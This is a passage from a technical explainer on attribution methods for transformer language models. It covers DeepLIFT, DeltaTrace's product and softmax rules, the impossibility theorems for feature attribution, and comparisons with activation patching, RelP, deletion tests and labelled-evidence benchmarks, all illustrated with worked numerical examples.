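In the miniature transformer, h rises from 0 to 3 and the neuron's output rises from 0 to 1, so the secant slope is 1/3. The derivative is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so multiplying it by the change in h would give an output change of 0 or 3 instead of 1.

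An operation with several inputs and outputs needs a matrix D that turns the change in its inputs, Δa, into the change in its outputs, Δb:

Δb = D Δa

If m is the vector of slopes that arrives from above, the backward pass sends Dᵀm to the inputs. The adjoint identity gives ⟨m, Δb⟩ = ⟨Dᵀm, Δa⟩, so every step preserves the total. The pass starts with a slope of 1 at the output, and each input's score is its slope multiplied by its change, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). Biases have a score of zero because they are the same in both runs.

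Numerical analysts call such slopes a discrete gradient when the function has a single output. *Thermodynamic Structure and Composition in Nonlinear Convection-Diffusion* (2026) defines a discrete gradient as reproducing the exact change between two points and equaling the ordinary gradient when the points coincide. The averaged gradient in IG is one example. *Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) points out that there is only one discrete gradient with one input, but many with more inputs. A method of this kind must therefore choose a D for every operation that combines signals.

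### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT introduced this approach to attribution. Its Rescale rule uses the secant slope of an activation function. Consider a ReLU with a bias of −10 whose input rises from 0 to 10.1. Gradient times input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias, while DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to the input, which is the actual change in output.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* proposes a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions as two groups and gives each group its Shapley value. Suppose a ReLU without a bias starts from zero and receives contributions of 3 and −2. Rescale gives them 3 and −2, and RevealCancel gives them 2 and −1. Both pairs sum to the output of 1. RevealCancel did better at finding the pixels that distinguish one handwritten digit from another, but on simulated DNA sequences, using it in every layer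 added noise, and a mixture of the two rules worked better.

Attention needs rules for products and for a softmax inside the network. The 2017 paper has neither rule and leaves recurrent networks, which also multiply signals, as an open question. The earlier preprint, *Not Just a Black Box*, has a rule for products, but both versions consider a softmax only at the output and avoid it by explaining the logits.

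*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives an example in which scores computed without a product rule don't sum to the output. The function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) equals 1 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. With a zero baseline, using secant slopes for the ReLUs and the ordinary derivative for the product gives each input a score of 1, for a sum of 2. The preprint's product rule would give each input a score of 1/2.

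*Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019) applied DeepLIFT to BERT, which required rewriting the backward pass by hand. According to the paper, attention's multiple inputs and inner products complicate DeepLIFT, which was designed for feed-forward networks.

### DeltaTrace's rules for products

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplies rules for all the main operations of a transformer. It explains the log-probability of a whole stored response, including its reasoning, rather than one logit. The second run replaces the prompt tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token (EOS) and keeps the response fixed. A positive score means the token made the response more likely.

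Their rule for a product is the one in the DeepLIFT preprint:

Δ(ab) = b̄ Δa + ā Δb

where ā and b̄ are the averages of each factor over the two runs. To derive it, we expand the change into b₀Δa + a₀Δb + ΔaΔb and give half of the last term to each factor. The rule applies directly to three parts of a transformer:

| Operation | Change between the runs |
|---|---|
| Attention weights P times values V | P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄ |
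| Queries Q times keys K | ΔQ K̄ᵀ + Q̄ ΔKᵀ |
| Gated MLP, up value u times s = SiLU(g) | s̄ Δu + ū Δs |

In the gated MLP, the secant slope of SiLU then converts Δs into a change in the gate projection g.

RMSNorm multiplies the stream x by 1/r, where r is the root mean square (with ε included). The same rule gives

Δ(x/r) = (average of 1/r) Δx + x̄ Δ(1/r)

and some algebra expresses the change in 1/r through the change in x:

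Δ(1/r) = −2⟨x̄, Δx⟩ / (d r₀ r₁ (r₀ + r₁))

where d is the number of coordinates. A learned scale only multiplies the result.

For example, if the stream changes from (4, 3) to (3, 4) and the output is the first normalised coordinate, the output falls by 0.283, from 1.131 to 0.849. The rule assigns −0.144 to the first coordinate and −0.139 to the second. The second coordinate receives a negative share because its growth raises the divisor. The divisor is 3.54 in both runs, so holding it fixed would also give an exact sum, but it would assign the whole −0.283 to the first coordinate.

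### The softmax rule

The softmax caused LTP and AttnLRP to lose part of their totals. Liang and colleagues avoid the loss by working with logarithms. The logarithm of a softmax probability pᵢ is its score zᵢ minus a constant shared by the whole row. The secant slope that converts a change in log pᵢ into a change in pᵢ is

ℓᵢ = Δpᵢ / Δ(log pᵢ)

which is known as the logarithmic mean of the two probabilities. The probabilities sum to one in both runs, so their changes must sum to zero. This determines the change in the shared constant, and the result is

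Δpᵢ = ℓᵢ (Δzᵢ − Σⱼ ℓⱼΔzⱼ / Σⱼ ℓⱼ)

The subtracted term is a weighted average of the score changes. It accounts for the drop in the other tokens' weights when one token's score rises.

The earlier head has attention scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. If all four are zero in the second run, the output is 0.88 in the first run and 0 in the second. The product rule attributes 0.69 of this difference to the values and 0.19 to the weights, and the softmax rule assigns the full 0.19 to the first token's score. Unlike AttnLRP, the softmax rule preserves the total, and adding the same constant to both scores in both runs doesn't change the result.

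The same formula covers the softmax over the vocabulary, which is why the total can be a difference in log-probability.

### The miniature transformer

With the zero baseline as the second run, y rises from 0 to 4 while h rises from 0 to 3, so the slope that reaches h is 4/3. In the product uv, the averages are 1/2 for u and 1 for v. The slope of h is therefore 1 + 1 = 2 with respect to u and 1/2 with respect to v:

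u: 4/3 × 2 × 1 = 8/3

v: 4/3 × 1/2 × 2 = 4/3

The scores sum to 4 and are close to IG's 2.61 and 1.39. They match the earlier result of multiplying the IG shares of u and v in h by the rise in y. As before, they differ from IG on the whole network because a single slope of 4/3 does not account for the neuron switching on late.

Each local rule agrees with IG for its own operation, because a secant slope is the average derivative between two points and b̄ is the average of b along the line. The difference from IG comes only from multiplying these averages afterwards. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that DeepLIFT usually approximates IG well, especially in simple models.

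This backward pass can be expanded over residual paths by using each branch's D in place of its Jacobian. The expansion gives the same four path totals as the frozen map with a fixed ratio, but v now receives only part of the credit for the attention product.

### Cost and conditions

DeltaTrace needs two forward runs and one backward pass, which recomputes the intermediate activations one layer at a time. IG with 50 points needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes. However, IG works with any differentiable model and standard software, while DeltaTrace needs a special backward rule for each kind of nonlinear operation.

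Liang and colleagues did not run IG, so they did not measure how it compares with DeltaTrace in time or quality. They timed DeltaTrace against FlashTrace, an earlier method that traces importance back through long responses. For 16 examples on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 GB of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used at most 21.5 GB. DeltaTrace's additional memory grows linearly with the length of the text, but its computation in ordinary attention layers grows with the square of the length.

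The paper doesn't discuss limitations, but its proofs set some conditions. The softmax rule requires both runs to have the same set of unmasked positions. In a model that sends each token to a few of its MLPs, the router could break the equivalent condition if the two runs select different MLPs. Liang and colleagues prove that the scores sum to the change in log-probability but do not report how closely their computed scores match that change. HiLRP's results showed that proving each rule doesn't guarantee an accurate sum in software.

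### Experiments on reasoning models

The main experiments use Qwen3-8B and 1,243 examples that the developers of FlashTrace released. The examples include retrieval from long texts, questions that require combining facts, and mathematics problems. In the deletion test, Liang and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked tokens with EOS in 20 steps and measured the area under the curve of the response's normalised score, where a smaller area is better.

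| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Retrieving 8 values of one key | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Retrieving the values of 8 keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest area of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. The three exceptions were the tasks that require several keys at once.

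The test gives DeltaTrace an advantage because it scores the same response and ends with the same EOS-filled prompt that DeltaTrace uses for its second run. IG would have had the same advantage with that prompt as its baseline, so including it in the comparison would have shown how much of the gain comes from the secant rules.

Liang and colleagues also measured how much of the labelled evidence each method ranked near the top. On four tasks that require following chains of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found 87.8% of the evidence on average, compared with 76.6% for FlashTrace and 79.0% for AttnLRP. On 48 HotpotQA examples, DeltaTrace selected all the supporting facts in 85.4% of cases and AttnLRP in 87.5%, a difference of one example.

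A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, which store information in a running memory instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. On this model, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 deletion tests and scored 95.8% for HotpotQA evidence, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues did not test the other five methods on this model.

### Choosing the second input

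The choice of second input matters as much here as the choice of baseline does in IG. In the miniature transformer, using u = 0 and v = 4 as the second input gives u an attribution of 5.33 and v an attribution of −1.33. Replacing words with EOS is one of many ways to choose the second input.

A zero vector is a particularly bad second input for RMSNorm because DeltaTrace's rule averages 1/r over the two endpoints, and with ε = 10⁻⁵, 1/r is 316 at zero. For the stream (3, 4), with the first coordinate as the output, the rule gives scores of about 304 and −303, which sum to the output of 0.85. IG's scores for the same change were 4.49 and −3.65. The EOS embedding is a learned vector and should avoid this extreme case, but a large difference in length between the two streams would cause a milder version of the same effect.

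### Splitting and grouping products

Giving each factor half of ΔaΔb is also a choice. Liang and colleagues note that

Δ(ab) = b₁ Δa + a₀ Δb

is equally exact. With a = u and b = v, it gives u the full 4 and v nothing. If we exchange the roles of u and v, u gets 4/3 and v gets 8/3. The symmetric rule is the average of the two.

*Order theory for discrete gradient methods* (2020) lists several general ways to construct a discrete gradient, including changing one coordinate at a time, a symmetrised version of that method, a construction based on the midpoint, and averaging the gradient along the line. For a single product, the last three all give the symmetric rule, which is a good argument for it, but they can differ for longer expressions.

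Writing the first block as h = u(1 + v) doesn't change the scores. The average of 1 + v is 2, so u still has a slope of 2, and v still has a slope of 1/2. LRP's equal split moved credit to the constant 1, which gets none here because it doesn't change between runs.

Regrouping three factors does change the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected to DeepLIFT on these grounds, arguing that finite slopes don't obey the chain rule. The formula they give as evidence involves only single numbers, and there the intermediate change cancels and the chain rule does hold. Their conclusion is still correct for operations with several inputs. Take the earlier product x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4 and a zero baseline:

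| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric rule, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Symmetric rule, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of two whole orderings, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Every row sums to 24. The third row uses DeltaTrace's method for the memory in Gated DeltaNet. This method applies the one-sided rule throughout the memory calculation, repeats this with the two runs exchanged, and averages the results, rather than splitting each product symmetrically. If x₁ is the stored memory, x₂ the gate that controls how much of it to keep, and x₃ the query that reads it, the gate gets no credit. Real gates are not zero in the second run, so the effect would usually be smaller.

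Grouping matters in an ordinary gated MLP too, because SiLU(g) is itself the product g·σ(g). Suppose the up value is 1 and g is 2 in the first run, and both are 0 in the second, so the neuron's output is 1.76 in the first run and 0 in the second. If we treat SiLU as one operation, as DeltaTrace does, the up value and g get 0.88 each. If we multiply the up value by g first and then by σ(g), the up value gets 0.69 and g gets 1.07.

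## What completeness leaves undetermined

Regrouping the factors of a product changed DeltaTrace's scores but not their sum. Completeness is a single equation that fixes only the total, so adding numbers that sum to zero to a complete set of scores gives another complete set. A complete set of n scores therefore has n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the miniature transformer, scores of 4 − t for u and t for v are complete for every t. With one score per token, a 1,000-token prompt leaves 999 degrees of freedom, and a split over the residual paths of a 32-layer model leaves about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

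Requiring completeness for every model and prompt doesn't narrow the choice of attribution rule much. A rule that always assigns the whole change in output to the first token would also meet that requirement.

### What each method adds

Each method fixes the remaining numbers by a further choice, which may be a route, a local rule or a decision about what to freeze. For the miniature transformer, with a zero baseline where the method needs one, the results are:

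| Method | Further choice | u | v | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Straight line | 2.61 | 1.39 | none |
| Shapley value | Average over all orders | 2.5 | 1.5 | none |
| DeltaTrace | Secant slopes, symmetric product rule | 2.67 | 1.33 | none |
| AttnLRP | Proportional shares, products halved | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Frozen map | v and the neuron's slope fixed | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Frozen map | v and the neuron's ratio fixed | 4 | 0 | none |

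Every row in the table sums to 4. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that determine an attribution: how to represent a missing feature, the reference point, the path, the distribution of perturbations and the conservation rule. Their list has no separate entry for what to hold fixed, although that choice alone lowers v's score from 2 to 0.

Adding axioms narrows the range of possible attributions, but often leaves more than one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) counts every weighted average of single-path methods as a path method. In the miniature transformer, paths that never double back still allow any score for u between 1 and 4.

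*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It also shows that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a function always outputs 5, no input affects the output, so every input should score zero, but completeness requires the scores to sum to 5. Frozen maps and LRP can avoid this by assigning the 5 to a bias term.

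### Path labels depend on how the network is written

We can write the first block of the miniature transformer in two ways:

h = u + uv

h = 0.5u + (0.5u + uv)

The second line moves half of the skip connection's copy of u into the attention branch. The function is the same, but every path's score changes:

| Residual path | Derivative with respect to u, first form | Second form | IG total, first form | Second form |
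|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip both blocks | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attention only | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| MLP only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Attention, then MLP | 2 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

If we move c copies of u instead of half a copy, the four derivatives are 1 − c, 2 + c, 1 − c and 2 + c, which sum to 6 for any c. With c = 3 they are −2, 5, −2 and 5, and Shu's ratio R falls from 3.6 to 0.62. The same function therefore shows strong agreement between pathways in one form and cancellation in the other.

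It might seem that a real transformer avoids this because its skip connections always have weight 1. But we can restore that weight by rescaling the stream. With s = 2h, the first block becomes

s = u + (u + 2uv)

The MLP then takes s/2 as input and doubles its output, and the final layer halves the stream. The path terms are still 0.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 2.5.

Normalisation does more to prevent this rewriting, because a branch that receives only the normalised stream can't exactly copy the original stream for every input. The rewriting therefore isn't generally possible in a pre-normalisation transformer, but it is still possible for the frozen map of a single prompt, where the divisor is constant.

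IG scores at the input are the same in every form because they depend only on the function, the baseline and the integration route. A method that aims to describe the network's internals should not be required to have this implementation invariance, since two networks can compute the same function in quite different ways. But the two forms above hardly differ in how they compute h, so a path's score partly reflects how we choose to divide the computation between skip and branch.

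### The impossibility theorems

Even if everyone agreed on a route or rule, the scores might not answer the questions people ask of them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, studied one such question: how does the output respond if we change one feature by up to some distance δ from its current value? Their main theorem assumes the following:

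- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) minus the output at the baseline, or minus its average if the baseline is a distribution.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. IG's linearity and dummy axioms together imply this.
- A distant baseline: at least part of the baseline lies more than δ away from the feature's current value.
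- A rich class of models: whatever the model does near x, the class includes models that continue that behaviour in straight pieces further out. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

A test can use the scores to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Its success rate for each hypothesis is the worst case over all models that fit that hypothesis. A coin toss has success rates that sum to 1. By the theorem, no test based only on complete and linear scores can achieve a higher sum.

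Two functions of one input show why:

f_A(x) = x

f_B(x) = 1.5x − 2.5 max(0, x − 0.8)

The functions f_A and f_B both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. With a zero baseline, a complete method must therefore give x = 1 a score of 1 for both functions. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f_A and decreases f_B, so inferring the direction of this change from the score would give the wrong answer for one of them.

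Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general theorem in the same way. They choose any behaviour near x, then adjust the slope of a linear piece outside that region until the output at the baseline produces the desired score. For several features, they sum one such function per feature, and linearity keeps the scores separate.

The proof doesn't rely on the freedom that completeness leaves. With a single baseline point, complete and linear methods must all give a feature in such a sum the score

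fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

IG and the Shapley value therefore agree on these counterexamples, and a better integration path wouldn't help. The score correctly measures the effect of resetting the feature to its baseline, but that effect may give no information about the effect of a small change at the current value.

Smooth functions can cause the same problem. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) applies IG to exp(−x²) with a zero baseline. The score is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative on both sides of zero, even though increasing x raises the output on the left and lowers it on the right.

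The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for the functions axⁿ − x, where a is random. At x = 1, with suitable baselines centred on zero, the score and the derivative have opposite signs for a quarter to a half of these functions.

### Which methods the theorem covers

Bilodeau and colleagues name IG and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. For the other methods we can check the definitions and the example f_B at x = 1:

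| Method | Score of x | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| IG or DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 1 | none |
| Frozen map, neuron's ratio fixed | 1 | none |
| Frozen map, neuron's slope fixed | −1 | 2 |
| LRP, basic rule with bias in the divisor | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | none |

DeepLIFT and DeltaTrace depend on how the network computes its function, so they don't fit the theorem's formal definition of an attribution method. But the same counterexamples apply to them if each feature has a separate branch, because the secant slopes must reproduce that branch's change in output.

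Frozen maps and LRP divide up f(x) without a baseline, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. In this example, fixing the slope gives a score with the correct sign because the bias absorbs the difference, while fixing the ratio gives a score as misleading as IG's. Methods outside the theorem can still fail, as the frozen map does when it gives v a score of zero in the miniature transformer.

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it does better. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough. However, they choose the neighbourhood after the model. If we fix the neighbourhood first, a function can be flat at x but bend sharply elsewhere in the neighbourhood, so its gradient at x is the same as a constant function's.

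Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that remain possible, measured by how well those functions could fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if we know only that the function is differentiable, but becomes informative if we also know that the function has small slopes and little curvature, or if someone certifies that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. For a language model, we would have to get such knowledge from measurements of how far the linear prediction holds, like those of Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez.

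### Experiments and replies

To test whether the problems in the counterexamples also occur in real networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

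The test of direction put IG at an unnecessary disadvantage. A score above a threshold counted as a prediction that raising the feature would help. But an IG score contains the factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ, so a feature below its baseline gets a negative score even in a linear model with a positive weight. One of the two baselines was each feature's mean, and many features fall below their mean. IG generally did better with the other baseline, each feature's minimum, which avoids this problem. Dividing each score by xⱼ − x′ⱼ would have made the test fairer. The flaw in this test doesn't weaken the theorem, which covers every possible test.

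Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task first, then choose a method that addresses it directly. For some tasks, running the model many times is enough. Their example tests whether changing ten pixels by 5% changes the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect with a probability above 90% and without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this isn't practical for all the embedding coordinates of a prompt.

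*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies this advice to components of language models. The method keeps a random number of the highest-scoring components, replaces the others with values from a different prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Repeating this with a new random number each time produces a ranking. On average, the scores after one step of plain gradient descent are equivalent to a weighted form of IG, and further training adapts them to the chosen task.

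Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, mainly because the method optimises a loss that the user defines. This is a good reply, though it supports the ranking only for the question that the loss represents. They also argue that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. This isn't sufficient, because the theorem covers any test based on complete and linear scores, including one that uses only their order.

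*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but they did propose querying the model directly. *Sum-of-Parts* itself proposes scoring groups of features. In the miniature transformer, we could assign the 2 from the attention product to the group {u, v} instead of dividing it between u and v. But this would not help with f_B, which has only one input.

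This theorem limits what a user can infer from IG and SHAP scores. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that reasonable requirements conflict, but IG and SHAP meet both of its axioms, so those two requirements are compatible.

### Backward attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows that the gradient and a family of LRP rules weight trajectories through the same network differently. It builds on a game by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos in which two players move through a ReLU network from output to input.

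In the version that gives the gradient, the game stops if it reaches an inactive neuron. At an active neuron, the game moves to a randomly chosen input, with probability proportional to the absolute value of the input's weight. If the weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Each step multiplies the trajectory's value by the sum of the absolute weights at that neuron, so a trajectory's expected contribution is the product of the absolute weights along it. To get the derivative for an input, we add the contributions of trajectories that reach it on the first player's turn and subtract the contributions of those that reach it on the opponent's.

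In a second version, the players choose each input in proportion to its contribution (weight times activation). Biases and the stabiliser ε act as exits. This gives the αβ rule, which is the earlier β rule with α = 1 + β.

We can apply these weightings to the miniature transformer with v fixed at 2. At each addition to the stream, we share relevance in proportion to the terms and apply the αβ rule only to the neuron:

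| Residual path | Gradient | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip both blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MLP only | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Attention, then MLP | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| MLP bias | none | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Each column has the same routes, and both LRP columns sum to the output. Setting α = 3 and β = 2 gives the frozen map with the slope fixed.

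Trajectories contain more information than an attribution map, which only adds up their values at each input. Researchers replaced the trained weights of an image classifier, ViT-B/16, with random ones, layer by layer from the output. The distribution of trajectories changed as soon as one layer was randomised, and soon differed from the original about as much as that of a fully random network. Yet after full randomisation, the maps from the αβ rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value with the originals. Similar maps can therefore come from very different trajectories. But differences between trajectories accumulate over the layers, so a large distance between them doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in the output.

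The game makes the choice of weighting explicit but doesn't determine it. Besides α and β, it has a "temperature" that controls how strongly the players favour the largest contributions, and the best setting varies with the evaluation measure. The paper calls its results "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities" and acknowledges that other games are possible. The exact results cover ReLU networks and, for transformers, only maps with attention weights, normalisation statistics and gates held fixed. They don't cover the softmax rules of AttnLRP or DeltaTrace. The game also takes the network's graph as given, so moving half of u from the skip connection into the attention branch changes the trajectories' weights just as it changed the path terms.

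## How the methods compare with interventions and with labelled evidence

Many different sets of scores can satisfy completeness, so researchers also test attribution methods by experiment. They replace parts of the model's computation, delete inputs in order of score, or check whether high scores fall on words known to matter. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Activation patching

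Activation patching measures the effect of a component by replacing its value. It uses an original prompt and a patch prompt that differs in one important detail, such as which of two names appears twice. The model runs on both, then runs on the original again with component n set to its value from the patch run. If L is the quantity to explain, usually a difference between two logits, then

effect of n = L(original, with n replaced) − L(original)

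This measures the real model, so it includes the effect of every nonlinearity downstream of n. It takes a separate forward pass for each component, which is slow if the components are neurons.

The effects have no fixed total. In the miniature transformer, the neuron receives the copy of u and the attention output. We can replace either one with its baseline value of zero, or start from the baseline run and insert its actual value:

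| Signal | Change in y when removed | Change in y when inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of u in the stream | −2 | 1 |
| Attention output | −3 | 2 |
| Sum | −5 | 3 |

The difference between the two runs is 4. The neuron contributes 1 of this, but only when both signals are present. Removal counts that 1 in the effect of each signal, while insertion counts it in neither. A complete set of scores must sum to 4, so it can't match either column.

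Patching can also miss components that matter. If two heads do the same job, removing one may leave the output unchanged because the other still does it. And a patched run combines values from two prompts, a combination that might never occur on real text.

### Attribution patching and RelP

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies each component's change by the gradient in the original run:

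estimated effect of n = (patch value − original value) · ∂L/∂n

Attribution patching is gradient times input with a second prompt as the baseline. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and it is inaccurate where the gradient poorly predicts the effect of large changes. For the attention output in the miniature transformer, it predicts −2 × 2 = −4 instead of −3.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with the slopes from layer-wise relevance propagation. It holds the normalisation divisor fixed, uses the ratio of output to input for activation functions, and halves the gradient at gated products. It takes the same number of passes as the gradient method.

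How accurately these slopes predict a patch's effect depends on the size and kind of change. For the earlier stream (3, 4), the output, which is the first coordinate after RMSNorm, is 0.85. If the patch changes the stream to (−3, 4), its length stays the same and the output falls by 1.70. The gradient predicts a fall of 1.09, while the slope with the divisor fixed predicts 1.70 exactly. But if the patch halves the stream, the output doesn't change. The gradient predicts this correctly, while the slope with the divisor fixed predicts a fall of 0.42.

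Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. The patch prompt swapped the two names. These are the Pearson correlations for four of their eight models:

| Component | Estimate | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
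| Residual stream | RelP | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.769 | 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | Attribution patching | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.942 | 0.395 |
| Attention outputs | RelP | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.956 | 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | Attribution patching | 0.195 | 0.006 | 0.910 | 0.471 |
| MLP outputs | RelP | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.622 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, with attention outputs in GPT-2 small the only exception. The largest gains were for MLP outputs, particularly in GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding, and linear approximations of it are unreliable. RelP's correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

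A Pearson correlation ignores scale, so a value near 1 doesn't mean that the estimated effects have the right size. It can also depend heavily on one or two components with very large effects.

RelP's scores don't need to conserve a total, because the effects they estimate don't add up to a fixed total. LRP's conservation applies when its slopes are multiplied by the activations, whereas RelP multiplies them by the change in activations between two prompts. In the example with (−3, 4), the first product equals the output, 0.85, and the second is −1.70. The RelP experiments also didn't use the special attention rule that the paper lists, so even the underlying slopes don't conserve relevance. DeltaTrace's secant slopes would conserve the change between the two prompts, but the RelP experiments don't include them.

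In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with IG at finding circuits, small sets of components that can do a task alone. They tested Pythia-70M on choosing between singular and plural verbs, using either sparse autoencoder features or ordinary neurons as components. They kept the highest-scoring components, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. RelP was about as good as IG with 10 steps, and somewhat better in two settings, including circuits of neurons. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

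### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes inputs in order of score, highest first, and records how quickly the output falls. Unlike patching one component at a time, it measures the joint effect of many removals. It is also easy to run on any model, which is why the experiments described so far often use it.

The test uses only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether their sum is right. In the miniature transformer, deleting u first takes y from 4 to 0, while deleting v first takes it to 1, and deleting u next takes it to 0. A method therefore does well if it ranks u above v. IG, AttnLRP and both frozen maps all do, so they get identical results even though their scores for v range from 0 to 2. Adding 10 to both scores would raise the total by 20 without changing the result.

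Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. If we blank out "of" in "The capital of France is", the probability of "Paris" may fall because the model relied on that word, or because such broken sentences are rare in its training data. The problem gets worse as we blank out more words.

Replacing words with others that fit avoids broken sentences, but the test then measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. IG's baselines impose the same limit. The replacement can also favour one method, as in DeltaTrace's experiments, where the second run and the deletion test used the same filler token.

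### Labelled evidence

A third kind of test needs no altered inputs. In "The keys near the door are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, so a good explanation of why the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" should assign "keys" a high score.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built such a test from about 29,000 real sentences. They used a parser to label each verb's subject and explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They compared ALTI-Logit with two variants of LRP (AttnLRP and one with fixed attention weights).

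ALTI-Logit starts from direct logit attribution and leaves the MLP terms as they are. It holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed and splits each attention term over the token positions that the block reads from. Because the vector at each position already contains information from other tokens, ALTI-Logit also builds a table for each layer showing how much each position contributes to the attention block's output. It multiplies these tables across layers to trace the scores back to the input tokens.

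Apart from biases, the token scores sum to the logit only when the MLP terms are included. The tables also measure contributions to the whole output vector, including parts that don't affect the logit. ALTI-Logit shares this weakness with Unpack.

The following table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient at each token, not multiplied by the input.

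| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, attention fixed | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | none | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | none | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
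| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. Llama's gated MLPs don't seem to explain it, because neither GPT-2 nor BERT has them, yet AttnLRP beats LRP with fixed attention on BERT and loses to it on GPT-2.

The results also depend on the measure. One measure counted a token as correct if it was in the subject and had a positive score, or was outside the subject and had a score of zero or below. Only gradient times input approached or exceeded the random score on this measure, although it did poorly on the others. The gradient's size is never negative, so its result of 0.041 on BERT probably just reflects the share of tokens that belong to subjects. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure rests on a bad assumption, because words outside the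 subject can legitimately support the right verb.

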